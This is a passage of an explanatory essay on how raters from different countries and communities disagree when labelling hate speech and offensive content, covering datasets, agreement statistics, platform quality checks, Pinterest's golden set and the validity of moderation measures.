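Even careful prescriptive labelling usually loses some useful information. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters seldom record which guideline they relied on. Two raters might both mark the photograph "not violating", one because of the exception for reclaimed slurs and the other because he didn't recognise the slur. Meta's moderators likewise had not recorded their reasons when they reviewed the Arabic post.

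### The data that exist

A global platform also needs to know how far raters' own opinions depend on where they come from. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for datasets that could be used to measure this and found 1,062 candidate records. Only 8 datasets recorded both where the raters came from and demographic details such as age and gender.

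The study with the most ratings per item is *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, by Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021). They asked 1,696 internet users in eight countries, including Brazil, Egypt, India and the United States, how severe different kinds of harmful content were. In every country, perceived severity rose slowly among the milder kinds and steeply among the worst, but respondents in different countries disagreed about which kinds were worst. Ratings of sexually explicit language differed sharply between countries, while respondents in all eight thought support for mass murder very harmful.

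*DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced safety ratings for conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The larger version has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India, according to *SimBench* (2025), a later collection that reuses it. The raters judged whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe for any reason. Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed the ratings and found that a majority of the Indian raters called the reply unsafe in 223 conversations, compared with 127 for a majority of the American raters.

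Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, built CREHate, a set of 1,580 English posts. Because most hate speech datasets come largely from American users, they collected 600 of the posts themselves by searching for insults that people in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa had listed. Five people from each of those countries and five from the United States labelled each post after reading a definition and some examples. The majority label in each country became that country's label. The five countries' labels all matched on only 56.2% of the posts.

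That figure makes the countries look further apart than they are. Suppose 70% of people in both Britain and Australia consider a post hateful. A panel of five will have a majority for "hateful" about 84% of the time, so a British panel and an Australian one will agree only about 73% of the time, even though the two publics have identical views. Agreement between actual pairs of countries ranged from 74.0% of posts (Singapore and South Africa) to 83.7% (Australia and Britain).

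Lee and colleagues compared agreement between countries with agreement between random groups of five, drawn from all 25 people who had labelled a post. Countries agreed less often than the random groups, by an average of 2.58 standard deviations, which is unlikely to be chance. But with 1,580 posts, one standard deviation is at most about one percentage point, so nationality reduced agreement by less than three percentage points on average. The reduction was larger for pairs of countries with very different cultures, such as Singapore and South Africa.

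Some of the disagreement probably came from differences in knowledge rather than values. One post asks why somebody planted trees in Harlem and answers that they are for public transit. The racist joke likens Black people to monkeys, but a reader has to know that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York to understand it. Only the South African panel labelled it not hateful.

For *D3CODE* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate how offensive 4,554 English comments were on a five-point scale. At least three people from each region rated every comment. Their earlier analysis of the ratings, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), found significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Average scores ranged from 0.80 in both Oceania and the group of countries around China to 1.19 in the Arab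 countries. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for age, gender and socio-economic status.

Half of the D3CODE raters had read a definition of extremely offensive language. The definition narrowed the gap between regions but didn't close it. Comments that named a social group, such as Muslims or transgender people, divided the regions more than other comments did.

Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. This difference is surprising, because Ghanaians and Nigerians are unlikely to find American internet comments clearer than Americans do. Raters may differ in how readily they admit confusion, in which case some of the ratings are guesses.

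| Data | What raters judged | Countries | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 66 kinds of harmful content | 8 | About 740 |
| DICES | 990 chatbot conversations | 2 | About 70 |
| CREHate | 1,580 posts | 5 | About 25 |
| D3CODE | 4,554 comments | 21 | At least 24 |

The best-known survey of this kind on a topic other than speech is the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. Players decide whom the car should kill, for example an elderly pedestrian or a child. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players in most places preferred to save more people over fewer and humans over animals, but the preference for saving the young over the old was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

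Critics object that the dilemmas leave out most of what makes real decisions hard. The player knows exactly who will die, while a car's software has only probabilities. The game also forces players to choose between the two sides. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people answer that the car should treat both sides equally, they mostly did. A moderation survey has a similar weakness if it shows raters a caption without its author, audience or replies.

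### How much of the difference is cultural

To test whether culture matters after accounting for other facts about a rater, Saakyan and colleagues assigned each rater to a cultural zone based on the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of beliefs in many countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had used the survey to map countries on two axes. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and gay people. Each zone groups countries with similar values and history, even if they are far apart, so the Philippines is in the Latin American zone.

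The researchers' basic model treats each rating as a sum:

H_ij = β₀ + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

H_ij is the rating that rater i gives to item j, and β₀ is the average rating. The term u_i is how much stricter or more lenient rater i is than the average rater, v_j is how much worse or milder item j is than the average item, and ε_ij is the remainder. Suppose the average rating is 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 4, and a rater who is usually 0.6 points stricter than others rates a post that usually scores 1.2 points above average. The model predicts a rating of 1.0 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.8. If she gives the post a 3, ε_ij is 0.2.

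The fuller model adds facts about the rater:

H_ij = β₀ + β_A·A_i + β_G·G_i + β_E·E_i + β_C·C_i + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

Here A_i, G_i and E_i are the rater's age group, gender and ethnicity, and C_i is the rater's cultural zone. Each β is the number of points that belonging to a group adds or takes away. If people in the strict rater's zone are on average 0.2 points stricter than similar people elsewhere, β_C accounts for 0.2 of her 0.6 points and u_i accounts for the other 0.4. For yes-or-no ratings, the same kind of sum predicts the logarithm of the odds of a yes.

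In six of the eight datasets, adding the zone significantly improved the model even when it already included the demographic facts. Two of those six, including D3CODE, had no data on ethnicity, so the zone may partly reflect ethnicity in those two. NLPositionality, one of the two datasets without an improvement, could hardly have shown one because 97% of its raters came from a single zone.

Cultural zone has a small effect. Averaged over the eight datasets, it explained about 5% of the variance between raters on its own, roughly as much as age, gender and ethnicity combined. Even this average depends heavily on CulturalFrames, a set of AI-generated images, where the figure was 18%. Without that dataset, the average is about 3%. Raters from each culture judged a separate set of images in CulturalFrames, so it is hard to tell whether the differences come from stricter raters or worse images.

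Knowing a rater's zone therefore helps little in guessing how strict that rater is. Because zone explains only 5% of the variance, knowing it reduces the typical error by only about 2.5%. In D3CODE, Davani and colleagues attributed 39.5% of the variance in ratings to differences between individuals, 2.9% to country and 0.7% to region. A company that hires three people in each of twenty countries and treats them as representatives of their cultures will mostly measure differences between individuals.

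The 5% may also understate culture's importance, because β_C adds the same amount to a rater's judgement of every item. Suppose Dutch and Brazilian raters are equally strict on average but object to different posts. Then β_C is zero for both, and the model counts their disagreement as part of ε_ij. Jiang and colleagues found such differences when people in different countries ranked the same harms in different orders. Researchers have to compare judgements item by item to detect them.

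### Posts that one group of countries objects to

Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants, such as "secular and self-expression". For each item, they estimated how likely it was that most people in each quadrant would call it unsafe. They classed an item as culturally sensitive if it was more likely than not that a majority in exactly one quadrant would call it unsafe. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items met this test. A platform with no raters from the objecting quadrant would have labelled those items safe.

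One comment in D3CODE scolded the Roman Catholic Church for being slow to learn. All five raters from traditional, self-expression countries found it offensive, but none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did.

The 10% is a rough estimate, partly because the method accepts a quadrant with only three ratings. An item can count as sensitive if two of three raters in one quadrant object to it and none of three in another does. But if opinion in both quadrants were evenly divided, panels of three would still differ enough to pass the test about 22% of the time. When the researchers required 70% confidence instead of 50%, the share of sensitive items fell to about 3%. The stricter test probably excludes some real differences too, since small panels can rarely reach 70% confidence.

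DICES gives firmer evidence, because dozens of people rated each conversation. In that dataset, 13.1% of items were sensitive. The Indian group alone objected to 107 replies, and the American group alone objected to 23. If the two countries had the same views and the splits were due to chance, these two counts would be about equal.

Saakyan and colleagues call these items false negatives, or missed violations, which assumes that one quadrant's objection is enough to make an item unsafe. The comment about the Catholic Church criticises an institution, which Meta's rules mostly allow. A platform that removed everything any quadrant objected to might remove the friends' photograph because many people in some countries disapprove of gay men. The researchers warn that always siding with the group that objects could lead to censorship. Davani and colleagues say that their results are not meant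 to define platform policies, and that a group doesn't necessarily need different rules because it is more ready to call things offensive.

Asking people in every quadrant about every post would be expensive, so Saakyan and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the raters. They trained two small models on the ratings and prompted two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to predict each quadrant's verdict. On DICES and CREHate, the models did better than a rule that labels everything unsafe. On D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with raters from all four quadrants, they did not reliably beat that rule. This is a good reason to test a model before replacing raters with it. But the models tested were small or cheap, and much stronger ones are now available, so the result doesn't rule out using a model.

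The small models had some success at the narrower task of telling sensitive comments, which only one quadrant found offensive, from comments that no quadrant did. The better model had an F1 score of 0.72. F1 combines the share of sensitive comments that a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Half of the comments were sensitive, so flagging every comment would have scored 0.67. A platform could use such a model to choose which posts to send to an international panel, but the benefit would be modest, and models trained on D3CODE did poorly at this task on the other datasets.

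### Disagreement within the targeted group

Gay men seem the obvious people to ask about the friends' photograph. Chance and colleagues tested how far members of a targeted group agree, using slurs for gay men, Black people and women. They chose 100 texts for each slur, and 21 raters from the targeted communities completed the task, six to nine per slur. The raters said whether the slur was derogatory in each text, whom it was aimed at and whether the author was reclaiming it. They also said whether a moderation system should report the text, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author did not.

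The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Across all the questions, alpha was 0.15 for the slur for gay men, 0.06 for the slur for Black people and 0.21 for the slur for women. It was between 0.17 and 0.20 for the question closest to the invented case, whether to report the text if its author belongs to the group. Agreement was generally higher on whether the word was derogatory, but alpha for that question never exceeded 0.33.

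Some raters disagreed because they imagined different contexts. One text called women by the slur and said they badly wanted "a lemonade moment". One rater took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who made the album *Lemonade*, while another did not understand it. In an interview, a trans rater said that the slur for gay men was not theirs to reclaim, because mainly gay men had reclaimed it. It is therefore unclear who belongs to the group that can reclaim the slur.

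The sample was small and unusual. The researchers recruited through networks for Black people, queer people and women who work in AI. 54 people signed up, and the study ended with 21 finished sets of labels. The researchers don't claim that the sample represents the communities, and its figures can't be used to estimate how divided gay men in general are. But it is enough to refute the idea that members of a group will agree simply because they belong to it.

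The raters gave their own opinions without training, so these are descriptive labels. Agreement was close to the kappa of 0.20 that Röttger and colleagues found among people asked for their personal feelings, though the two studies used different texts and questions. The raters saw only the text. If they had also seen the author's profile and the replies, they would probably have agreed more often about what was going on, though not necessarily about whether it was acceptable.

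Chance and colleagues also compared the raters with Perspective API, a Google service that scores how likely a comment is to be an attack on somebody's identity. The average gap between its score and the share of raters who wanted the text reported was 0.30 when raters supposed the author belonged to the group and 0.22 when they supposed the author was an outsider. The difference was much larger for the slur for Black people, with gaps of 0.42 and 0.14. For the slur for women, the gap was slightly smaller when raters supposed the author belonged to the group.

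These gaps are rough measures, because one rater in six moves the share by 17 percentage points. On a text that divided the community evenly, even a perfect score would differ from the share among six raters by about 0.16 on average. That could explain a gap of 0.14 but not one of 0.42. Some individual errors are also clear. For example, Perspective API gave a high score to a remark about smoking twenty cigarettes at once, in which the supposed slur was British slang for a cigarette.

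### One country, three languages

*Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (Ferrara, 2026) compared the hateful comments that people in Singapore wrote in English, Chinese and Malay, rather than asking raters to judge the same posts. The comments came from a collection of 31 million posts and comments on Facebook, Reddit and YouTube in 2025. Of these, 1.76 million mentioned one of eleven groups, such as Muslims, migrant workers or gay people. The study confirmed 3,323 comments as hateful.

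Ferrara measured the differences with Cramér's V, which is 0 if all three languages have the same mix of comments and 1 if the mixes are as different as possible. It was 0.25 for the groups attacked. English comments attacked a wide range of groups, Chinese ones concentrated on local Chinese people and mainland Chinese immigrants, and Malay ones on religious groups and LGBTQ people. The languages differed less in the threat that a comment attributed to its target, such as taking jobs or committing crimes (0.15), and least in moral language (0.08).

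If this is right, a rule or detector built around kinds of accusation should transfer between languages better than one built around particular targets. Platforms would still need local people to identify the groups under attack and the names used for them, as Meta does for its slur lists.

However, this comparison relies on labels from language models that were given the Chinese and Malay comments in English machine translation. Translation can remove local idiom and make different ways of expressing hatred look alike. This would affect the accusations and moral language, which a model has to interpret, more than the targets, which comments usually name. Ferrara repeated the analysis with another model, but this doesn't help if the translations are at fault. In a check, labels based on the original languages agreed only moderately with those based on translations (kappa = 0.56).

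The main model, Phi-4, agreed closely with human labels on an ordinary sample of 89 comments, with a kappa of 0.91. On 211 deliberately difficult comments, none of eight models scored above about 0.42. The finding about targets is fairly convincing, since it is hard to see how translation would produce it. Native speakers need to confirm the finding that moral language barely varies, especially for Malay, which supplied only 403 of the hateful comments.

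### How many raters, and from where

The number of raters a platform needs depends on how divided its users are. If 60% of a country's users find a post hateful, a panel of five will return the minority's verdict about 32% of the time, a panel of 25 about 15% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 2% of the time. If 90% of users agree, a panel of five will do so less than 1% of the time. It makes sense to start with a few raters and add more for the posts that split them.

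Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's beliefs about a single example takes dozens, if not hundreds, of raters. They cite a study that used 641 raters for only 15 examples. A platform can't collect that many ratings for every post, but it might for a few that test a disputed part of its policy. Three raters per region, as in D3CODE, are enough to compare regions over thousands of comments but too few to establish what people in a region think of any one comment.

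Prescriptive labelling needs fewer raters but more preparation. A few people who know the policy and the local slang are usually more useful than a large crowd given a short definition. Röttger and colleagues still recommend raters with varied backgrounds, because guidelines always have gaps and raters fill them with their own views.

Where raters should come from depends on whose norms the platform has chosen and who will see the posts. Recruiting in proportion to users draws most raters from the countries with the most users, whereas recruiting equally from every country gives a small country the same weight as India. For the friends' caption, the most useful raters are gay men who speak the author's dialect, and their nationality matters mainly because it affects how they use the word.

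Researchers use country as a proxy for culture because it is easy to record, but they have to decide which country to count for someone who has moved. Saakyan and colleagues prefer country of birth or longest residence, since recent immigrants may not yet share local values, and people with several nationalities may report whichever pays best on a labelling site. In DIVE, another set of AI-generated images, country of birth helped predict ratings, but nationality did not.

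People who join online panels may also differ from others in their country. Davani and colleagues accepted only people who said they were highly proficient in English. In Egypt or Vietnam, such people have probably had more contact with American culture than their neighbours, so the study may understate the differences between countries. More than two thirds of the raters in China were between 30 and 50 years old, a far higher share than in the other countries, which could partly explain why they found so little offensive.

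Asking raters about their values may work better than asking where they live. The D3CODE raters also answered a questionnaire about six moral concerns. Those who scored one point above their country's average for concern about harm to others rated comments 0.14 points higher, while the country's average had no statistically clear effect. But the questionnaire has 36 statements, which is a lot to add to a task that typically takes 13 minutes.

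Some questions are too sensitive for a general panel. Davani and colleagues did not ask about sexual orientation, so nobody can use D3CODE to compare gay raters with others in the same country. Where the law punishes gay people, they have good reason not to identify themselves to a technology company, even though they best understand the slurs they have reclaimed. A platform may have to reach them through local organisations they trust.

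## Measuring agreement and correctness

Once people have labelled some posts, a platform can check whether they gave the same post the same label and whether that label was correct. Agreement is easier to measure because it requires only two people and a set of posts, while measuring correctness also requires someone to write an answer key.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two moderators label the same 100 posts. Both call 5 of them violating and 85 fine. They disagree on the other 10, and each calls 5 of those violating. They agree on 90 posts, so their raw agreement is 0.90.

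Chance alone would produce most of that agreement. Each moderator calls 10 posts in 100 violating. If both had given out their labels at random in those proportions, they would both have chosen "violating" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of posts and "fine" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and so agreed on 82%. Cohen's kappa shows how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

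Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For these moderators, κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the share of posts on which the moderators disagree, 0.10. D_e is the probability that two different labels drawn at random from all 200 would disagree. Of those labels, 20 are "violating" and 180 are "fine", so D_e is 0.181 and alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha's advantage is that it also works with more than two raters, with posts that some raters skipped, and with severity scales, where it can treat a gap between 1 and 4 as worse than a gap between 1 and 2.

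Now suppose the moderators label another 100 posts. They agree that 45 are violating and 45 are fine, and they again split on 10, five each way. Raw agreement is still 0.90. But each moderator now calls half the posts violating, so they would agree by chance on only 50%, and kappa is 0.80.

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing this paradox, in which agreement is high but kappa is low because one label is much more common than the other. The low kappa reflects a real problem, though it seems unfair to the moderators, who disagreed on 10 posts in both samples. When one moderator calls a post violating, the other agrees only half the time in the sample with few violations, compared with nine times in ten in the balanced sample.

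Moderators who are good at their job can have a low kappa. Suppose each of them correctly judges 95% of the posts that violate the policy and 95% of those that don't, and their mistakes are independent. Their kappa will be about 0.81 if half the posts violate the policy and about 0.45 if 5% do.

Real violations can be much rarer than that. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. They based this on 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022, each labelled by three trained native speakers. On a random sample of these tweets, the same two moderators would have a kappa of only 0.05, because about 19 in every 20 of each moderator's flags would be mistakes.

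Kappa therefore describes the moderators and the sample together. A platform shouldn't set one pass mark for every team, or conclude from a lower kappa that its hate speech reviewers are worse than its spam reviewers. It should also report agreement on violating posts separately. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a dataset of about 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement of 92%. A majority of raters called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but all raters did so for only 1.3%.

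Experienced moderators also disagree. Gordon and colleagues mention a study of a popular Reddit forum whose moderators had a kappa of 0.46 and disagreed about 29% of the posts they had removed.

### How platforms check decisions

TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* describes two main ways to find mistakes, besides appeals. In quality sampling, someone rechecks a sample of past decisions. In reverse quality sampling, the platform mixes posts with known answers into the ordinary queue and sees how reviewers handle them.

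Meta uses repeat reviews to estimate its precision, the share of the posts it acted on that broke its rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may check a sampled post, with a third person settling any disagreement. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. By Meta's own later judgement, about one in eleven of its actions on Facebook was a mistake.

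Precision doesn't measure missed violations, because Meta samples only posts it acted on. To find missed violations, Meta must sample posts it left up, which takes far more work. At the rate Tonneau and colleagues found, a reviewer would have to read about 34,500 random tweets to find 100 hateful ones.

A repeat review can also reproduce the original mistake. If both reviewers see the friends' photograph without the affectionate replies, both will probably apply Meta's default for unclear cases and remove it, and the removal will count as correct. TSPA classifies missing information as a technical error, in which the reviewer decides correctly based on what they can see but the outcome is still wrong. A second reviewer will catch this error only if they can see more than the first.

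Seeding known cases lets a platform test the distinctions it cares about, such as the one between the friends' caption and the jeering stranger's. The planted posts must look like live ones, which is hard when reviewers normally check the author's history. The answers attached to planted posts also go out of date. For a post containing "tugeges", the Kikuyu word whose meaning shifted in Kenyan politics, the answer might have been right in 2022 but wrong by 2025.

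### Pinterest's golden set

A golden set is a larger and more permanent answer key. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, describe how Pinterest built and used one. They rank the people and systems that supply labels in a "Pyramid of Truth". Policy experts are at the top, because they write the policy and have the final word on what it means. Subject matter experts, who are highly trained and label the golden set, come next, followed by the experienced reviewers who supervise everyday work. Language models, classifiers and large teams of non-expert reviewers are at the bottom. They are less trustworthy but cheap enough to use on many posts.

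Experts have limited time, so Pinterest tries not to have them label examples that resemble ones already in the set. Software assigns each image to one of 256 clusters of similar images, and the set's coverage is the share of clusters that have at least one image in the set. A separate model estimates how much each new candidate resembles the set, and the experts label the candidates that resemble it least.

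This is a sensible way to find unusual pictures, but it would not help with the invented case. The friend and the jeering stranger posted the same photograph, so both posts would fall into the same cluster. The set could include only one of them and have the same coverage. A platform that wants to test contextual judgement has to add such pairs deliberately.

Pinterest measures reliability and correctness separately. Reliability is how consistently different labellers judge the same content, and Pinterest measures it with Cohen's kappa. Correctness is how well their labels match the golden set. If kappa is low, Tian and colleagues suspect that the policy is ambiguous or that training has failed, and they review both. If kappa is high but correctness is low, the labellers are all making the same mistake, perhaps because they have misunderstood one part of the policy, and the remedy is to retrain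 everyone on that part.

They also used a golden set of adult content to compare language models with people. The published results are differences, in percentage points, from the score of a single non-expert reviewer:

| Labeller | Accuracy | Share of violations found | Share of acceptable content flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three non-experts | +3.6 | +4.0 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | +0.9 | +13.5 | +16.5 |
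| GPT-5, prompt designed to avoid false positives | −5.8 | −10.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced prompt | −3.2 | +9.0 | +20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | −6.9 | +22.5 | +47.7 |

With the balanced prompt, GPT-5 was about as accurate as one non-expert reviewer, but it found more violations and wrongly flagged much more acceptable content. Changing the prompt eliminated the extra false positives, but GPT-5 then found fewer violations than the reviewer. Three people voting did better than one person on both measures.

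These models are now well behind the best available, and adult content is easier to judge than reclaimed slurs. The set also contains roughly equal numbers of violating and acceptable examples, so its results understate how many of a model's flags would be wrong on a platform where violations are rare. The comparison still shows why a single accuracy figure is a poor basis for choosing a labeller. Pinterest has since replaced majority votes among three people with a language model when estimating how common violations are, which made labelling more than 30 times cheaper. It keeps checking the model against new additions to the golden set, in case the content changes in ways the model can't handle.

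Tian and colleagues conclude that the models still fall short of expert quality. That is plausible, but their table has no score for the experts, whose answers were used to score everyone else. To measure the gap, Pinterest would need other experts to label the same content without seeing those answers. If the new experts matched the answers on 90% of items, a model that also scored 90% would already be performing like an expert.

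### Whose answers are in the key

A golden set measures how faithfully people apply the policy as its writers understand it. When Pinterest changes a policy, for example, experts relabel the whole set under the new wording and see which answers have changed. Pinterest then scores every reviewer and model against the new answers.

The correct label for the comment that all six friends must be mentally ill because they are gay changed from "violating" to "not violating" when Meta loosened its rules on 7 January 2025. A reviewer who labelled it "violating" both before and after the change would have been correct the first time and incorrect the second. A company that wants reviewers to follow its current policy needs to know when their labels don't match it. But a reviewer's score against the policy is no evidence that the new policy is better than the old one, or that users accept it.

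A golden set also cannot show that a policy is bad. When Meta banned all uses of "shaheed" for people on its list of dangerous individuals, the correct decision under the policy was to remove a resident's complaint about a road named after such a man. A team that removed every such complaint would have scored perfectly on both agreement and correctness.

TSPA recognises the problem, and the first likely cause of bad decisions on its list is policies that don't match the platform's goals. Another is reviewers misapplying the policy, for example when a team in a particular country introduces "a source of cultural bias". Some teams do this, but a team can also differ from the golden set because it knows something the experts don't.

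Dutch reviewers who left up videos of Zwarte Piet in blackface would be misapplying Meta's rule, which names blackface explicitly. Meta could still learn from the pattern how far its rule departs from what many Dutch people accept. Reviewers who remove photographs of gay couples out of disapproval are also misapplying the policy, and the company should stop them.

Kenyan reviewers who left up "tugeges" in early 2025 would also have scored badly, because the word was on Meta's slur list. But the list was wrong, and the reviewers would have been right about how Kenyans were using the word. In other cases, a policy bans degrading pictures without defining them, and reviewers in two countries disagree about whether a picture is degrading. Neither team has made a mistake, and the people who wrote the policy still have to decide whose reading counts.

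A percentage score hides these differences. Suppose a platform adds 200 test posts to its moderators' queue and marks their decisions against an outdated list of insults. Twenty of the posts contain a word that is on the list but is no longer insulting. A team that follows the list scores 100%. A team that knows the word's current meaning and judges every other post correctly scores 90%, so the manager sends it for retraining.

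Asking reviewers for their reasons would help, because somebody can check a claim such as "people now say this about any politician's followers". The platform can also compare a team's labels on posts from its own country with those on similar posts from elsewhere. A team that disagrees with the key only on local posts probably has local knowledge, while one that disagrees with it everywhere is more likely to have different values or have misunderstood the rule. This is only a rough guide, since people can have strong values about local subjects.

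### Reliable but not valid

Social scientists have long used the concepts of reliability and validity to explain how everybody can agree on a bad measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) introduced these ideas to researchers who study the fairness of automated decisions. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results for similar inputs, and valid if the results mean what people take them to mean. Bathroom scales that always add three kilos are reliable but not valid.

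Researchers often want to measure a construct, an abstraction such as social status that nobody can observe directly. They have to infer it from things they can observe, and every such inference rests on assumptions. Some US school districts, for example, judged how effective teachers were from changes in their pupils' test scores. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, so the measure was unreliable. Steadier scores would have been reliable, but still a poor measure of effectiveness if test results miss much of what good teachers do.

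Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects. The examples below show how a classifier that scores how hateful a post is could fail on each one.

| Aspect | What it requires | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | The results look plausible | A remark about smoking gets a high score because "fag" is also British slang for a cigarette |
| Content validity | The measure covers the whole construct and nothing else | The classifier looks for slurs and misses sarcastic insults |
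| Convergent validity | The results match those of other sound measures | The only classifier that agrees with it learned from the same labels |
| Discriminant validity | The results don't track something different | Scores rise with any kind of swearing |
| Predictive validity | The results predict related facts that the measure didn't use | The people described in high-scoring posts complain no more often than others |
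| Hypothesis validity | The results support well-founded beliefs about the subject | A forum notorious for abuse scores no higher than one about gardening |
| Consequential validity | The effects of using the measure are acceptable | Gay men stop posting about themselves |

They leave out agreement between raters, which they consider less relevant to quantitative methods. It is essential in moderation because the labels come from people, and inconsistent labels make it hard to judge anything else. But none of the failures in the table would necessarily lower kappa, since raters can agree with each other while applying a bad rule.

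Measurement is harder still when people disagree about what the construct means. Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness as essentially contested, in Gallie's sense. Their main example is COMPAS, a system used in US courts to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. The company behind it replied that Black and white defendants with high-risk scores were equally likely to reoffend. Both sets of figures were correct. When the two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can satisfy both definitions of fairness, so people have to decide which matters more. Jacobs and Wallach argue that presenting this value judgement as mathematics hides it from the people it affects.

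A platform can have the same kind of dispute without noticing. One team wants to remove posts that score above 0.7, another wants to wait until 0.8, and both use charts to make their case. They may actually disagree about whether the distress of an older gay man who sees the friends' caption counts as a harm, a question that test data can't settle.

Jacobs and Wallach think people can measure a contested construct without first agreeing on one meaning, as long as they state which understanding of it they are using. By that standard, a golden set can be a valid measure of what Pinterest's policy prohibits, but it is misleading to present a score from it as a measure of what is indecent.

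Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) turned this into a four-level procedure in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. The first level is the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word such as "demeaning". The second is a narrower, explicit definition. The third is the set of instruments built to match that definition, such as rater guidelines or a classifier, and the fourth is the measurements they produce. In their example, the definition might consist of patterns in a text, such as comparing a group of people to animals or to a disease.

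The procedure separates arguments about the definition from arguments about the instruments. People who know nothing about classifiers can still notice that a list of patterns omits slurs, or ignores the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". If a company goes straight from the word "demeaning" to a trained classifier, those people have nothing they can easily criticise. Wallach and colleagues also answer researchers who think testing against labelled data is enough, calling that "a single, very narrow definition of validity".

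The history of Perspective API supports them. This Google service, which closes at the end of 2026, scores comments for toxicity and similar qualities. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied the service. They point out that tests of its toxicity score usually relied on labels made under the same scheme as its training data. A good result therefore showed that the service followed the scheme, but not that the scheme captured toxicity.

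The scheme had its own faults. Google's published definition required a toxic comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion, but the instructions to raters let them apply the label if either condition held. The service was also not very reliable over time, because Google retrained it without publishing a record of the changes. When other researchers used a later version to rescore a standard set of prompts, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. Using the later version also changed the ranking of 37 language models that a public benchmark had compared using the service.

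A model can also agree closely with a good answer key even if what it measures changes from one group to another. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models on HateCheck, a public set of short test sentences with agreed labels. They used its 421 templates to put seven groups into otherwise identical sentences, so "I really can't stand women like you" also appears with "Muslims", "trans people" or another group in place of "women". Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful sentences a model caught and the share of acceptable ones it passed, was above 0.95 for all four models.

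Yet one model missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and another missed them 4.4 points more often. When the models explained their answers, they tended to describe a sentence about women as personal dislike and the same sentence about another group as an attack on a protected group. Giving them HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap. The explanations are weaker evidence than the errors, because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. The errors alone show that these two models did not apply the same standard to every group. Anyone who used them to compare abuse of women with abuse of Muslims would underestimate the abuse of women.

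### A ceiling on accuracy

Even a valid measure can't please people who disagree. Suppose raters are unanimous about half of a platform's posts and split 60 to 40 on the other half. A system must give each post one label. The best it can do is to choose the more popular label every time, which matches every rater on the unanimous posts and 60% of raters on the divided ones. Its chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen rater is then

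0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.80

If a system gives each post a single label, its average agreement with individual raters cannot exceed the share of raters who chose the more popular label, averaged over all posts. A better model or better training data cannot raise this limit.

The usual way of testing a classifier hides this ceiling. Researchers combine each post's labels into one, often by majority vote, and compare the classifier with the result. The system above would score 100%, although on average one rater in five would reject its decision. Some dataset makers go further and discard the disputed posts, which would raise the invented platform's ceiling itself to 100%. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, found that the makers of nine out of 135 hate speech datasets had done this.

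Gordon and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. Some disagreements in the raw labels arise only because people click the wrong button, misread posts or change their minds, so they defined a rater's primary label as the one the rater would give most often if asked about the same post repeatedly. Their method, the disagreement deconvolution, uses questions that raters answered more than once to estimate how often a label differs from the rater's primary one. For datasets without repeated questions, it estimates this statistically from the pattern of everyone's answers. It then works out how many raters really hold each view, and compares the classifier's decision with each rater's primary label.

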